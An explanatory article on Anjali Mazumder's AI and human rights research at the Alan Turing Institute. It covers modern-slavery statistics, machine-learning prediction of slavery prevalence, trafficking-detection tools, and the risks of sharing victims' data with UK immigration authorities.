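# Anjali Mazumder's AI, Justice and Human Rights programme at the Alan Turing Institute

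## The programme, its leader and the problem it started from

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national research centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. The government founded it in 2015 and provides most of its funding. It is based at the British Library in London. The statistician Anjali Mazumder established the institute's research theme on AI and human rights. The theme's first subject was modern slavery, the UK's umbrella term for slavery, servitude, forced labour and human trafficking. Mazumder co-organised Code 8.7, an initiative on using AI against these crimes, then worked on a UK study of how sharing data about victims can harm them. In 2026 she and partner organisations produced SAFE AI, a governance framework for humanitarian organisations that use AI. Nearly all of this work has several authors.

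### Training and early research

Mazumder holds a doctorate in statistics from Oxford, with a 2010 thesis on planning in forensic DNA identification. A 2019 World Justice Project biography lists two master's degrees from Toronto and earlier posts at the Medical Research Council, the University of Warwick, the Forensic Science Service and Canada's Institute for Work & Health. She joined the advisory committee of Canada's National DNA Databank in 2012.

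Her main technical tool is the probabilistic graphical model. It consists of a diagram of uncertain quantities, with lines between those that depend directly on each other, and the probabilities that govern each dependence. Observing one quantity changes the probabilities of the others, so the model can be used to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence on a single question.

In a paternity case, for instance, the diagram would link the genotypes of the child, the mother and the alleged father to the question of whether this man is the father. The thesis took up a practical problem that comes before the verdict: which people and which genetic markers should a laboratory test, given that every test costs money? Mazumder and Lauritzen, in *Information-Theoretic Value of Evidence Analysis Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*, describe a measure, $I_q$, of how informative a body of evidence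 is about a forensic question. Information theory usually writes the expected reduction in uncertainty about a question $Q$ from evidence $X$ as

$$H(Q) - H(Q \mid X),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty before the test and $H(Q \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after it. An even-odds question carries one bit of uncertainty. A test that leaves 0.3 bits on average is therefore worth 0.7 bits, and a laboratory can weigh that against the price before it orders anything.

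The two had introduced the measure in *Informativeness of genetic markers for forensic inference* (2008). They found that it ranked most markers slightly differently from comparable measures, and that markers lost some of their value once the calculation allowed for mutation and for gene variants that a test fails to detect. Human rights is a very different subject but presents the same difficulty. According to the World Justice Project, Mazumder's research concerns decisions that rest on "complex, disparate and sparse data sources", a description that fits the data available on modern slavery.

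### Three strands, unevenly published

By 2019 Mazumder was thematic lead on AI, Justice and Human Rights at the institute and an assistant research professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to her biography from that year, she worked on using data science and AI against modern slavery and other exploitative crimes, on statistics and the law, and on measures of bias and fairness for algorithms in the justice system. Most of the later projects concern the first of these.

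The second strand produced a paper on fingerprint examiners, people who compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and judge whether the two share a source. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, start from a complaint about error rates. Researchers usually average these over many examiners and many comparisons, and the average mixes up how good the examiners are with how hard their comparisons were. The remedy, which the paper surveys largely from Luby's own earlier work, comes from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each examiner $i$ a proficiency $\theta_i$ and each comparison $j$ a difficulty $b_j$, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

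$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - b_j))}.$$

An examiner whose proficiency equals the difficulty of the comparison has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose proficiency is two units higher has a chance of about 88%.

The data came from the FBI's Black Box study, in which 169 examiners each judged roughly 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The overall false positive rate was 0.1%, and the false negative rate was 7.5%. Luby and colleagues found that estimated proficiency varied substantially even among examiners with almost the same raw score, between 94% and 96% correct. Some had been given harder pairs than others, and they also differed in how often they reached a firm conclusion.

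That last point is a problem for the headline rates, which leave out the 4,907 "inconclusive" answers among the 17,121 responses. It is also a problem for the basic Rasch analysis, which, for illustration, treats inconclusive answers as missing at random, although an examiner is presumably more likely to give one when the prints are poor. The paper returns to the problem with other models, including some that need no answer key and that estimate an examiner's tendency towards one decision or another.

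Published work by Mazumder on the third strand, fairness in justice algorithms, is hard to find. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, but its subject is much broader than algorithms in courts or police forces. It reviews the literature on data justice, the study of who gains and who loses from the way organisations collect and use data about people. Mazumder is the last of its twelve authors, who wrote it for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

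### The stated approach

Mazumder was still theme lead in March 2023, when the Alan Turing Institute (2023) published its strategy on equality, diversity and inclusion. She co-chaired the advisory group on the subject and was responsible for research. A later, undated biography, CDAC Network's *Dr Anjali Mazumder*, gives her title as Director of Accountability, Inclusion and Rights and credits her with establishing the AI and Human Rights theme. It also lists a visiting post at Cambridge and describes her as an elected trustee of the Royal Statistical Society and director of a company, Artworthy Systems.

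The Alan Turing Institute states the theme's purpose most plainly in a job advertisement, *Research Assistant, Data Sharing for Human Rights Applications*. The theme combines participation with algorithmic accountability. Participation generally means that the people a system affects help shape it. Algorithmic accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must be able to explain what a system does and answer for the results. The theme applies both "across the AI lifecycle", which in the advertisement includes data collection and data sharing as well as the design, development and deployment of a system. An audit of a finished model would miss harms from the earlier stages, such as a victim's details reaching the wrong hands before anyone has trained a model on them.

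The same advertisement shows how the theme was funded. The institute was a partner in the Modern Slavery and Human Rights Policy and Evidence Centre, a UK research centre, and the slavery work also drew on the institute's internal programmes for science and government, for finance, and for defence and security. Mazumder told DataIQ, a trade publication on data, that she worked across the institute's AI, defence and security, and public policy programmes. Human rights research at the Turing was therefore connected to the defence programme well before the government asked the whole institute to move towards defence.

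### The institute in 2025 and 2026

That request came in July 2025, when the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's board. In *Alan Turing Institute*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Vallance (2025) summarised the proposal as a shift to national security, defence and sovereign capability, and away from "a broad portfolio of projects". The institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work but said they would also continue their work on the environment and healthcare, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. In October they launched a new science and innovation programme, mainly covering defence, national security, health and the environment. It followed a restructuring and what Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, called "a raft of resignations".

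UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds the institute and distributes most government research money, published a midterm review in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel saw clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, along with stronger governance and the return of external scientific advice. UKRI promised to help the institute write a plan by September 2026, which others would then assess. By the end of November, reviewers had found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

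None of these accounts mentions the human rights theme. In October 2026 the institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* and listed its strategic mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. The absence of human rights from that list is weak evidence that the theme has closed, because the advertisement is for a language-modelling post and the theme has always drawn on several programmes at once.

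### What modern slavery covers

In *What is Modern Slavery?*, the statistician Bernard Silverman gives examples of modern slavery, including forced prostitution, domestic servitude, forced marriage, forced begging and benefit fraud, and forced labour on farms and fishing boats and in nail bars, car washes and construction. Two of the legal terms that modern slavery covers need to be distinguished.

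The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. The United Nations protocol of 2000 defines trafficking by three elements: an act, such as recruiting, moving or harbouring a person; a means, such as force, deception or the abuse of someone's vulnerability; and a purpose, which is exploitation. For a child, the act and the purpose are enough. Forced labour and trafficking overlap, but either can occur without the other. A labourer who works off an endless debt in his home village is in forced labour though nobody has trafficked him, and police may free a trafficked woman before anyone has put her to work.

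The main UK statute is the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman writes that it made the UK the first jurisdiction to bring all these abuses into a single offence. The Act has one offence for slavery, servitude and forced labour and another for trafficking, so "a single law" would be more accurate. The Act also requires businesses with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains.

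Victims come to official notice through the National Referral Mechanism (NRM), which the Home Office runs. People cannot apply directly. A "first responder", such as a police force, a local authority or one of a few charities, has to refer them, and adults must consent to their own referral. Officials first decide whether there are reasonable grounds to think the person is a victim, which gives access to support such as safe housing. They later make a final decision on the balance of probabilities. The NRM is also the country's main source of data on victims. Someone who fears the Home Office, perhaps because of their immigration status, has a reason to avoid referral, even though this means going without the support and being left out of the data.

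The international reference point is Target 8.7 of the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015 and after which Code 8.7 is named. It commits them to take effective measures to eradicate forced labour, end modern slavery and trafficking, and eliminate the worst forms of child labour. Its only deadline is 2025, for ending child labour in all its forms. That date has passed, and the International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that nearly 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024. DataIQ applied the 2025 deadline to all slavery and reported Mazumder as saying that meeting the goal would mean bringing 9,000 people a day out of slavery, which she thought might be overly optimistic. With the 40 million victims then estimated, that rate would take about twelve years, which fits the wider goals' 2030 deadline much better.

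### Counting a hidden crime

The 40 million figure is out of date. The International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the campaign group Walk Free estimated that about 50 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, some 28 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage. Forced marriage is not an offence in its own right under the Modern Slavery Act, so global and UK totals can differ because they cover different things.

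The more basic problem is that nobody has a list of victims to sample from. Exploiters conceal them, and many victims are afraid of the authorities or do not think of themselves as victims. Mazumder gave DataIQ the examples of workers at sea and domestic servants in private houses, whom few outsiders meet.

Statisticians have a partial way round this, multiple systems estimation, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose the police know of 400 victims and a charity knows of 300, and 60 people are on both lists. The police have then found 60 of the charity's 300, or a fifth. If they have found a fifth of all victims too, there must be about 2,000:

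$$N \approx \frac{400 \times 300}{60} = 2{,}000.$$

The step from "a fifth of the charity's list" to "a fifth of everyone" assumes that the lists are independent, and in practice they seldom are. If the police routinely pass cases to the charity and the overlap rises to 100, the estimate falls by 800 to 1,200 only because the two organisations cooperate. With more than two lists, a statistician can model some of this dependence, but adding lists doesn't help to count people who had no chance of appearing on any of them.

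Before the 2015 Act, Silverman used this method for the Home Office and estimated that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 victims, "under certain assumptions". In 2024 alone, the Home Office recorded more than 19,000 referrals to the NRM. The two numbers measure different things, since referrals are of possible victims and include people exploited abroad. Still, the estimate is a decade old and puts the whole hidden population below one year's referrals, so it is not much of a guide to the present.

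Researchers can draw on satellite images, mobile phone records and financial records. The University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, for example, looked for brick kilns in satellite images of India because kilns can indicate a risk of bonded labour. But DataIQ noted that analysts who merge such sources may miss some people and count others twice. Mazumder said in DataIQ that, beyond a total, she wanted to model the "pathways of exploitation", the steps by which a person comes under someone else's control, and to find the points where somebody could step in.

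## Using AI to find and predict exploitation, 2019 to 2021

Code 8.7 is a research community that brings computer scientists together with people who work against slavery. It began in February 2019 with a two-day conference of about 120 participants at UN headquarters in New York. Six organisations ran the conference, including the Turing, United Nations University, the Rights Lab at Nottingham and the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that promotes computing research. Mazumder represented the Turing on the organising committee.

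Mazumder told the conference that AI was not a complete solution. According to *Code 8.7* (Landman, Trodd and colleagues, 2019), she listed five uses for it: measuring how common slavery is and where people are vulnerable; preventing trafficking by understanding the pathways into it; finding perpetrators and victims; building tools whose results a court will accept; and directing support more efficiently. Nadya Bliss, who wrote up the session, added that developers must account for biased algorithms and the law, and that their teams need people who are not technologists.

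Much of the work presented measured proxies for slavery, such as the brick kilns the Rights Lab searched for. The organisers also saw plenty of basic research and small trials, but a gap between these and tools that worked at scale. Four survivors attended on scholarships. One, Sharlena Powell, found the event inclusive but objected to a remark that survivors rarely talk about the future, calling it disempowering.

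### The research agenda

In March 2020 CCC and Code 8.7 held a workshop for more than fifty researchers, practitioners and survivors. Mazumder was one of seven people on the steering committee, and Daniel Lopresti of Lehigh University was the lead organiser. The resulting report, CCC's *Applying AI in the Fight Against Modern Slavery* (2021), links goals from a 20-year roadmap for AI research in the US to five invented scenarios, most of them years or decades away, and contains no experiments.

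| Task | AI methods | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Help a survivor who faces eviction | A personal assistant that knows the user's history and can judge her state of mind | Misreading or manipulating a vulnerable person |
| Foresee when a community is close to exploitation | Machine learning on weather, migration, credit and conflict, with explanations and stated uncertainty | Out-of-date or unreliable data |
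| Combine records from around the world | Causal models, and transfer of what a system has learned in one place to another | Loss of privacy |
| Break up trafficking networks | Models of social networks | Pushing the crime somewhere else |
| Protect survivors' data | Synthetic data, computation on encrypted data, checks for bias | Leaks; harm to people because of race or immigration status |

Traffickers can use consumer technology too, and CCC expected an AI "arms race" with them. It also warned that technologies that increase surveillance can undermine human rights. Evaluation is difficult because baselines and control groups are rare, so a fall in trafficking in one town may only mean it has moved to the next.

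Some of the scenarios go against these warnings. In the first, a survivor called Susan asks only for somewhere to live, but the assistant that helps her find housing also gathers knowledge for researchers, social services and the police. The third has a "Global Observatory" that combines crime data with the addresses of known victims, photos from social media and, when needed, video from public places. CCC's safeguards include a log of who has opened the data and a yearly request for renewed consent, which could hardly reach everyone filmed in public. The safeguards would have to work very well, since CCC says that leaking even a small amount of one survivor's data could be devastating.

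### Pathways and proxies

The second scenario is closest to Mazumder's idea of modelling pathways of exploitation. A drought and then a flood ruin a farming community, nobody there can borrow at low interest, and people leave for exploitative work in the city. Somebody could intervene at each step, for example by offering low-interest loans.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people take jobs abroad through agents. Of these, 40% borrow money to pay the agent's fee, employers confiscate the passports of 25% of the borrowers, and half of the people without passports end up in forced labour:

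$$1{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 50.$$

Halving any one of the three proportions prevents 25 cases, so the best one to target is the one that costs least to halve. A cap on fees could protect people before they leave, whereas stopping employers from taking passports requires inspectors at the workplace. But the calculation holds only if each step helps to cause the next. If the agents who lend money just happen to be the ones who deal with abusive employers, banning the loans might change very little.

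Researchers rarely have records of each step, so they use proxy data, which are records of something visible that tends to accompany what is hidden. Financial transactions can serve as proxy data because traffickers may launder much of their income through legitimate banks. Mazumder's team looked for patterns in these transactions with network analysis and anomaly detection, according to ITU's *How AI is helping uncover modern slavery*, an account of a webinar from the UN's telecommunications agency. Network analysis treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so an analyst might notice the wages of twenty workers arriving in one person's account. Anomaly detection picks out accounts that behave unlike others of their kind. Banks cannot simply pool their customers' records for this work. ITU mentions multi-party computation as an alternative, which allows several institutions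 to calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

Investigators still need other evidence to confirm a suspicious pattern. They can match the phone numbers on wire transfers with those in advertisements for commercial sex, but Landman and colleagues describe using transactions to spot exploitative recruitment fees as unproven. Cash payments leave no bank record. Because traffickers are rare, even a detector that finds most of them can produce mostly false alerts. In another hypothetical example, if traffickers held 100 of a million accounts, and a detector found 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a trafficker.

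James Goulding's team at Nottingham checked its proxies against a field survey in Tanzania. Areas with more mobile money use were less vulnerable to domestic slavery and forced labour. But some areas with relatively high pay also showed signs of slavery. Goulding suggested to ITU that the prospect of good wages may have lured people into exploitation.

### Predicting slavery in 48 countries

Relationships like these, which do not follow a straight line, were one reason for the theme's most technical study of slavery. In *Machine learning methods for “wicked” problems*, Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the share of a country's population in slavery from other facts about the country. A "wicked" problem is a social problem with many tangled causes. Rosa Lavelle-Hill, of the Turing and the University of Tübingen, was the lead author, Mazumder was the third of five,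 and the others worked at Nottingham.

The team set out to predict prevalence estimates from Walk Free's Global Slavery Index, using only those based on Gallup World Poll surveys from 2016 and 2018. These cover 48 countries, 22 of them in both years, giving 70 data points. None is in western Europe or North America. The median prevalence was 0.46% of the population, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.26% and 0.77%. The team then collected 106 predictors from public sources such as the World Bank, covering subjects from sanitation to armed conflict.

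With more predictors than data points, a model easily overfits, which means that it fits accidents in its data and then fails on new cases. As an illustration, take five countries, three with high prevalence and two with low, and 106 yes-or-no predictors that are nothing but coin tosses. Each predictor has a 1 in 32 chance of sorting all five countries correctly. It has the same chance of getting all five backwards, which is just as useful to a model. The expected number of perfect but worthless predictors is therefore

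$$106 \times \frac{2}{32} \approx 6.6.$$

A model that can choose among 106 predictors will probably make no errors on the five countries, but it will do no better than chance on a sixth. With 70 data points, a perfect match by luck is very unlikely at first. But a flexible model keeps dividing the data, and after a few divisions it is again using the 106 predictors to separate a handful of countries.

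The team compared several kinds of model. Linear regression predicts from a weighted sum of the predictors. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether access to electricity is below a certain level, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The team tried these models with all the predictors and with about 35 chosen from earlier research. It also tried first compressing the predictors into a few components, each a weighted combination of related variables.

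The researchers tested each model by leaving out one of the 70 data points, fitting the model to the other 69 and predicting the missing figure, then repeating this for every point. The best model, a decision tree using six components, had an average error of 0.227 percentage points. Always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.366 and always guessing the median gave 0.349, so the model removed a little over a third of the error. The remaining error is still large compared with the median prevalence of 0.46%, and in a country of 50 million it amounts to more than 110,000 people. The model also tended to underestimate prevalence in the countries with the most slavery.

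The true error on an unfamiliar country is probably higher than 0.227. For the 22 countries with two entries, leaving out one year keeps the other in the training data, sometimes with the same predictor values. The researchers treated the two years as independent because Gallup draws a new random sample each time, but both samples come from the same country. They also chose the best of many candidates with the same test that produced the 0.227, and they kept no data back for a final check. Their reasons were that data was scarce and that they wanted to explain slavery more than to predict it.

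### Which predictors mattered

The six components were democratic rule, armed conflict, physical security of women, social inequality and discrimination, access to resources, and religious and political freedoms. A component ranked higher the more the predictions worsened when its values were shuffled among the countries. Access to resources, such as fuel, electricity, clean water, sanitation and education, ranked first in the best model.

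The paper's main emphasis is on women's physical security, which reflects how well a state protects women from violence such as rape and domestic abuse. Earlier quantitative models had left it out. In the paper's model, poor security was associated with higher predicted slavery mainly where access to resources was also poor.

The ranking differed among models of similar accuracy. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues examined five other models with an error within 2.5% of the best model's, a group statisticians call a Rashomon set. In three of them, the most important components were democratic rule and armed conflict, which the best model used little. Two of the models needed either women's security or access to resources, but not both, because the two overlap. Another model, a decision tree that used only the predictors from earlier research, had an error of 0.228. The long list of 106 predictors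 therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of the best short-list model, though it did draw attention to women's security.

### Cause and circularity

This design cannot show that poor security for women causes slavery, since a weak police force, for example, could produce both. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with poverty, which makes people easier to coerce, while slavery in turn lowers national income. To address the general problem, it compares rival models and warns that even an accurate model can give a misleading explanation. Comparing models is a good guard against reading too much into one, but it does not help if they all rely on the same non-causal correlation. The paper's subtitle still refers to "drivers" of slavery. A government could reasonably use the results to decide what to investigate next, but not to decide whether to spend money on electricity or on policing.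 National averages also reveal little about any one person's pathway.

Using the prevalence figures could also have made the exercise circular. Most countries in the Global Slavery Index have no survey, so Walk Free estimates their figures with a risk model. An algorithm trained on those figures would largely reproduce Walk Free's assumptions. The researchers left the figures out for this reason, which answers most of the objection. Five of their six components still resemble the risk factors in Walk Free's model. The researchers treat this as support for both the components and the model, but some resemblance was likely because both teams used similar national statistics.

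The survey-based figures are estimates, and the authors did not have the raw Gallup data behind them. They advise reading the figures as a reflection of slavery risk more than as a count. They also used the model to predict prevalence in 172 countries without surveys, but did not claim to improve on Walk Free's figures. The predictions for western Europe and North America need particular caution because the model had no examples from those regions to learn from.

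### Data for investors

In June 2021 other researchers at the Turing published *Data for investor action on modern slavery* (Ostmann, Harris and colleagues, 2021), a study of what investors can find out about forced labour in companies and their supply chains. They consulted more than 70 experts and concluded that investors need to know how serious the risk is for a given company and how well the company manages it. The published data has large gaps, and a company that looks for forced labour and reports it can appear worse than one that never looked.

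Proxies can help here too. A fishing vessel that rarely docks, or that switches off its satellite transponder, may be more likely to use forced labour, and an analyst can trace the vessel to its owner. Financial transaction data would be useful to investors, but few people outside banks and government agencies can see it. Ostmann and colleagues also recommend using software to read company statements in bulk and statistics to estimate what companies leave out. United Nations University (2023) took up the research in a paper on AI and investors' data needs.

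Florian Ostmann and Alex Harris of the Turing wrote the study with three researchers from the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law. Mazumder was not an author, and she is not in the team list in Modern Slavery PEC's *Modern slavery data for investors*, the project page of the policy centre that commissioned the study. Her theme is connected to the study through the institutions involved. In Bates Wells' *The Modern Slavery Act* (2020), an interview in a law firm's newsletter, she described a partnership between the Turing and the Bingham Centre, which led the policy centre. She also co-led a separate project there on data sharing, and Ostmann had attended the Code 8.7 workshop.

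### Whether to build at all

Tools that search for victims single out individuals, unlike national estimates and company ratings, so their mistakes can lead police to visit someone's home. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes one such tool, which scored groups of escort advertisements for signs of trafficking. It came out of a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, not Mazumder's theme.

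The researchers' examples of trafficking came from a few police contacts in particular regions, while many of their "ordinary" examples were sampled at random from everywhere. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the regions. The website was also a clue, since 57% of the labelled advertisements from one large site, Backpage, were in the trafficking group, against 50% of those from other sites. The remedies included balancing the two groups by site and location, removing place names, and using simpler models that people could inspect. Police users also wanted specific clues, such as movement between cities, instead of a single score. None of this corrects the labels, many of which rested on police suspicion. Hundman and colleagues acknowledge that only a real investigation can confirm a score.

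*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) questions whether anyone should build such tools. Nair's team, based in Montreal, had set out to detect trafficking in escort advertisements, but came to think that detection confuses consensual sex work with trafficking and exposes sex workers to police surveillance. Fear of monitoring can also lead sex workers to censor their advertisements and lose income. Some survivors do not want rescue or a prosecution, and some fear the justice system more than their traffickers.

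Their proposal, Radical Questioning, is a set of discussions that a team holds before it designs anything. The team asks what the problem is and who defined it, who has a stake in it, how those people understand justice and consent, and what ethical harms could follow. It then keeps asking the people affected for criticism and must be willing to stop the project. Nair's team set up an advisory board that included survivors, and turned its project into a tool that helps survivors keep and manage evidence.

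CCC had also wanted survivors involved and recommended hiring them as developers. But its workshop started from a list of AI research goals and looked for uses for them in fighting slavery, whereas Nair and colleagues first ask whether AI is a suitable response.

Their framework has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. It gives no rule for when to stop, it depends on trust that takes time and money to build, and a team that has already decided can treat the questions as a formality. The only evidence is one project, which did not measure whether the new tool helps survivors. The paper also does not consider the harm of leaving detection tools unbuilt. Hundman and colleagues credit the DARPA tools with contributing to at least three prosecutions and the rescue of more than 25 victims, but do not report how many people the tools wrongly flagged.

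At the 2019 conference, participants in one session agreed that even a rudimentary model was better than nothing, because the alternative was to allocate police and money based on anecdote or politics. That argument is fair for choosing between districts, but much weaker for choosing which woman's advertisement the police should investigate, since without the model they might have left her alone.

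## How sharing data about victims can harm them, 2020 to 2024

Mazumder led her next project with Mark Briers, also of the Turing. It began from the concern that organisations were sharing too little data about victims. Someone who has been in slavery may have dealt with a hospital, the police, border officials, a helpline and a bank, each of which has part of the information about what happened to them. The Modern Slavery PEC's project description, *Enabling trust, security and privacy in addressing modern slavery*, mentions both underuse and misuse of data, but the project's overall goal was to "enable data flows, access and sharing".

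The Turing's three partners were the Open Data Institute, which had worked on access to data; Oxford's Bonavero Institute, which had worked on data protection and human rights; and the Modern Slavery Data Group, led by Andrew Wallis, who founded the anti-slavery charity Unseen. According to Modern Slavery PEC, purely legal approaches to sharing data had not succeeded, despite great interest in data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf. The team wanted to add privacy-enhancing technology, which includes the multi-party computation proposed for banks.

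The project chose to focus on domestic servitude, because so little is known about it, and online sexual exploitation, because it was overwhelming policymakers. The project page lists no publications on either. The paper that came out of the research in 2024 covers modern slavery data in the UK as a whole, with no separate findings on these two problems. Although the team had set out to get data shared, the paper is largely about why people had good reason to withhold it.

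### Who took part

*The tensions of data sharing for human rights* (Hancock, Mahesh and colleagues, 2024) examines how data sharing meant to protect people can harm them. Jamie Hancock of the Turing was the lead author, and Mazumder was the last of the five authors listed. In 2021 and 2022, the team interviewed 37 people: 11 from non-profit organisations, 10 from law enforcement, 7 from the public sector, 6 from private companies and 3 researchers. The team also held three workshops with 16 participants and reviewed the relevant laws, policies and research.

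Workshop participants described which organisations gave data to which others, and drew a map together. The researchers then sent out a survey and added links from their own reading. The map shows a data ecosystem, a network of organisations that supply, pass on and use data about a problem. It includes charities, police forces, banks, supermarkets and Facebook. Most of the data starts with victims and the public and ends up with a few central organisations, including the Home Office and the Salvation Army, which held the contract for supporting victims at the time.

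The researchers found participants through existing contacts, by choosing people in relevant roles, and by asking interviewees to recommend others. This is a sensible way to reach prominent people in a small field, but the sample is not statistically representative, and recommendations can miss people whom nobody in the network knows or likes. The team interviewed no victims and did not ask participants to report victims' views, so the study is evidence of how professionals see the system.

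### Why professionals want to share

Most participants thought sharing data was important, and several thought it a moral duty. A police officer said people in the field "owe[d] it" to victims to use the data as fully as they could. A consultant pointed out that a detailed record can spare a victim from repeating a painful story to several agencies. Another worried that people would go without help because services did not communicate with each other.

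Withholding data also leaves a gap in knowledge. No single organisation sees a person's whole route through exploitation and then through the justice system, so nobody can say where an earlier intervention would have helped. Mazumder's idea of modelling pathways of exploitation was meant to fill this gap. One charity worker told Hancock and colleagues that without sharing, the field was "stabbing in the dark". They insist on weighing the risk of sharing against the risk of not sharing, although they measure neither.

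### One record, from the charity to the Home Office

Suppose a woman escapes from a house where she has worked unpaid for years and tells a support worker what happened. The support worker's charity can refer people to the NRM, the Home Office's referral system. The charity records her name and nationality, where she was held and who held her.

A charity that wrongly believes data protection law forbids sharing may withhold information from a service that could help a victim. A civil servant told the researchers that the "vast majority" of barriers to sharing were legal, yet most participants admitted that people in the field did not understand data protection law well. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, describes the law as enabling fair and proportionate sharing. Some charities did face real limits, because they had signed contracts that restricted what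 they could pass on.

The opposite mistake is to share data too casually. A consultant described charities' records as "ad hoc spreadsheets and thrown together systems", and a government employee said that sharing within law enforcement could be quite informal. An exploiter could learn where a victim now lives from a misdirected spreadsheet. But these comments are mostly accusations by people in one sector about another, and the paper doesn't document a particular leak or estimate how common bad practice is.

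If the woman agrees to a referral, her details go to the NRM, though she may not fully understand what she is agreeing to. JURIST's *UK's Modern Slavery Response Criticized for Transparency Deficit* covers a May 2024 report by the charity After Exploitation, which drew on 50 experts, including people who had been through the system. Those people said that others often submitted survivors' information to the NRM without informed consent. Their testimony partly fills the biggest gap in the Turing study, and makes it harder to dismiss the professionals' worries as rivalry between sectors.

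In the NRM her record becomes part of the national statistics, which can be skewed. One workshop participant thought that Romanian victims were over-represented because the authorities had put particular effort into finding them. To see how this works, imagine 100 Romanian and 100 Vietnamese victims in one region. If a specialist police unit finds 60% of the Romanians, and ordinary policing finds 20% of the Vietnamese, the records show

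$$100 \times 0.60 = 60 \quad \text{and} \quad 100 \times 0.20 = 20.$$

The two groups are the same size, but one looks three times as large in the records. A government that sends more police to the group with the larger figure will widen the gap, and the predictions of a model trained on the records will partly reflect where the police have looked. The data can also be misused politically. Ministers have alleged that many people claim to be victims to avoid deportation, an allegation that Hancock and colleagues say the government's own data does not support.

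Organisations usually remove names before they publish or share figures, but this may not be enough. For example, an anonymous table might show one Filipino woman in domestic servitude in a particular county, and a charity might write in its newsletter about helping a woman who fled a house in a named town there. Her former employer could easily connect the two. One charity worker told the researchers that someone with enough local knowledge may be able to identify a person from several anonymous sources. The organisations at the centre of the network have the most material for doing this, and according to the paper, organised criminals may too.

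The participants' most prominent fear was downstream reuse, in which a later recipient uses data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The Home Office decides whether the woman is a victim, but it also enforces immigration law, so it could remove her from the country if her visa has expired. Its Immigration Enforcement arm is one of the NRM's first responders.

She might then warn others to stay away. A consultant told the researchers that someone whose data has been used against them may not share it again. Careless sharing can therefore leave everyone with less data. This is plausible, but the researchers could not test it without talking to victims. The paper is suitably cautious in saying that sharing "may have led" to deportations or a loss of support. It gives no case in which the researchers traced a record from a charity or police force to a deportation.

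### The dispute over a firewall

The best-documented part of this problem is police sharing data directly with Immigration Enforcement. In December 2018 the campaign groups Liberty and Southall Black Sisters made a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a pattern in policing, and the first under a new scheme. They objected that police shared victims' and witnesses' details for immigration purposes, which deterred people from reporting crimes. They asked for a firewall, a policy that can contain up to three rules: officials don't ask about immigration status, don't tell the immigration authorities, or don't enforce immigration law against the person who came forward.

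The police inspectorate (HMICFRS), the College of Policing and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigated, and their report *Safe to share?* (2020) agreed that significant harm was occurring, because victims with insecure immigration status feared that a report to the police would reach the Home Office. The investigators found no intention within the police to put immigration enforcement first, though officers sometimes did so in practice. They also found no evidence that sharing data with the Home Office protected victims of domestic abuse. They relied heavily on case examples and could not measure the harm, because neither the police nor the Home Office kept data linking the crimes people had suffered to immigration referrals.

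The investigators asked police to immediately stop sharing data with the immigration system only when a domestic abuse victim's immigration status was merely in doubt. For everyone else, they recommended a Home Office review that would consider a firewall. They warned that a complete firewall could harm the public interest, and noted that the law requires police and other designated organisations to share information through the NRM. Hancock and colleagues therefore overstate the recommendations when they write that this investigation called for a firewall between slavery data and the immigration system.

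Home Office (2021) rejected both a complete and a time-limited firewall as unworkable and disproportionate. Police had not carried out the interim halt. Some of the department's reasons concern victims' own interests, since exploiters often lie to people about their immigration status and only the Home Office can confirm it. In one case, a man in domestic servitude did not know whether he could stay in Britain because his brother had taken his passport and visa, and a check showed that he had the right to be there. Such checks can help victims, but a lawyer or support organisation could request one with the victim's agreement, which is close to what the investigators had proposed for domestic abuse.

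According to the department's figures, police referred 211 migrant victims of domestic abuse to Immigration Enforcement between April 2020 and March 2021, 12 of whom turned out to be British citizens. By October 2021 the authorities had detained or removed none of the 211, and had granted 56 applications to stay. This is reassuring about those people, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about victims too frightened to go to the police at all. The figures also cover a minority of the 1,336 police referrals of crime victims that the Home Office's *Equality and Community Impact Assessment* gives for that 12-month period.

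The Home Office offered a protocol instead of a firewall. Under it, Immigration Enforcement would take no action against a victim during an investigation and prosecution, while she received advice on applying to stay. This was a temporary version of the "don't enforce" rule, and the police could still share victims' details with Immigration Enforcement. Liberty and Southall Black Sisters opposed the protocol, and Liberty continued to argue that a firewall should cover victims and witnesses of every crime.

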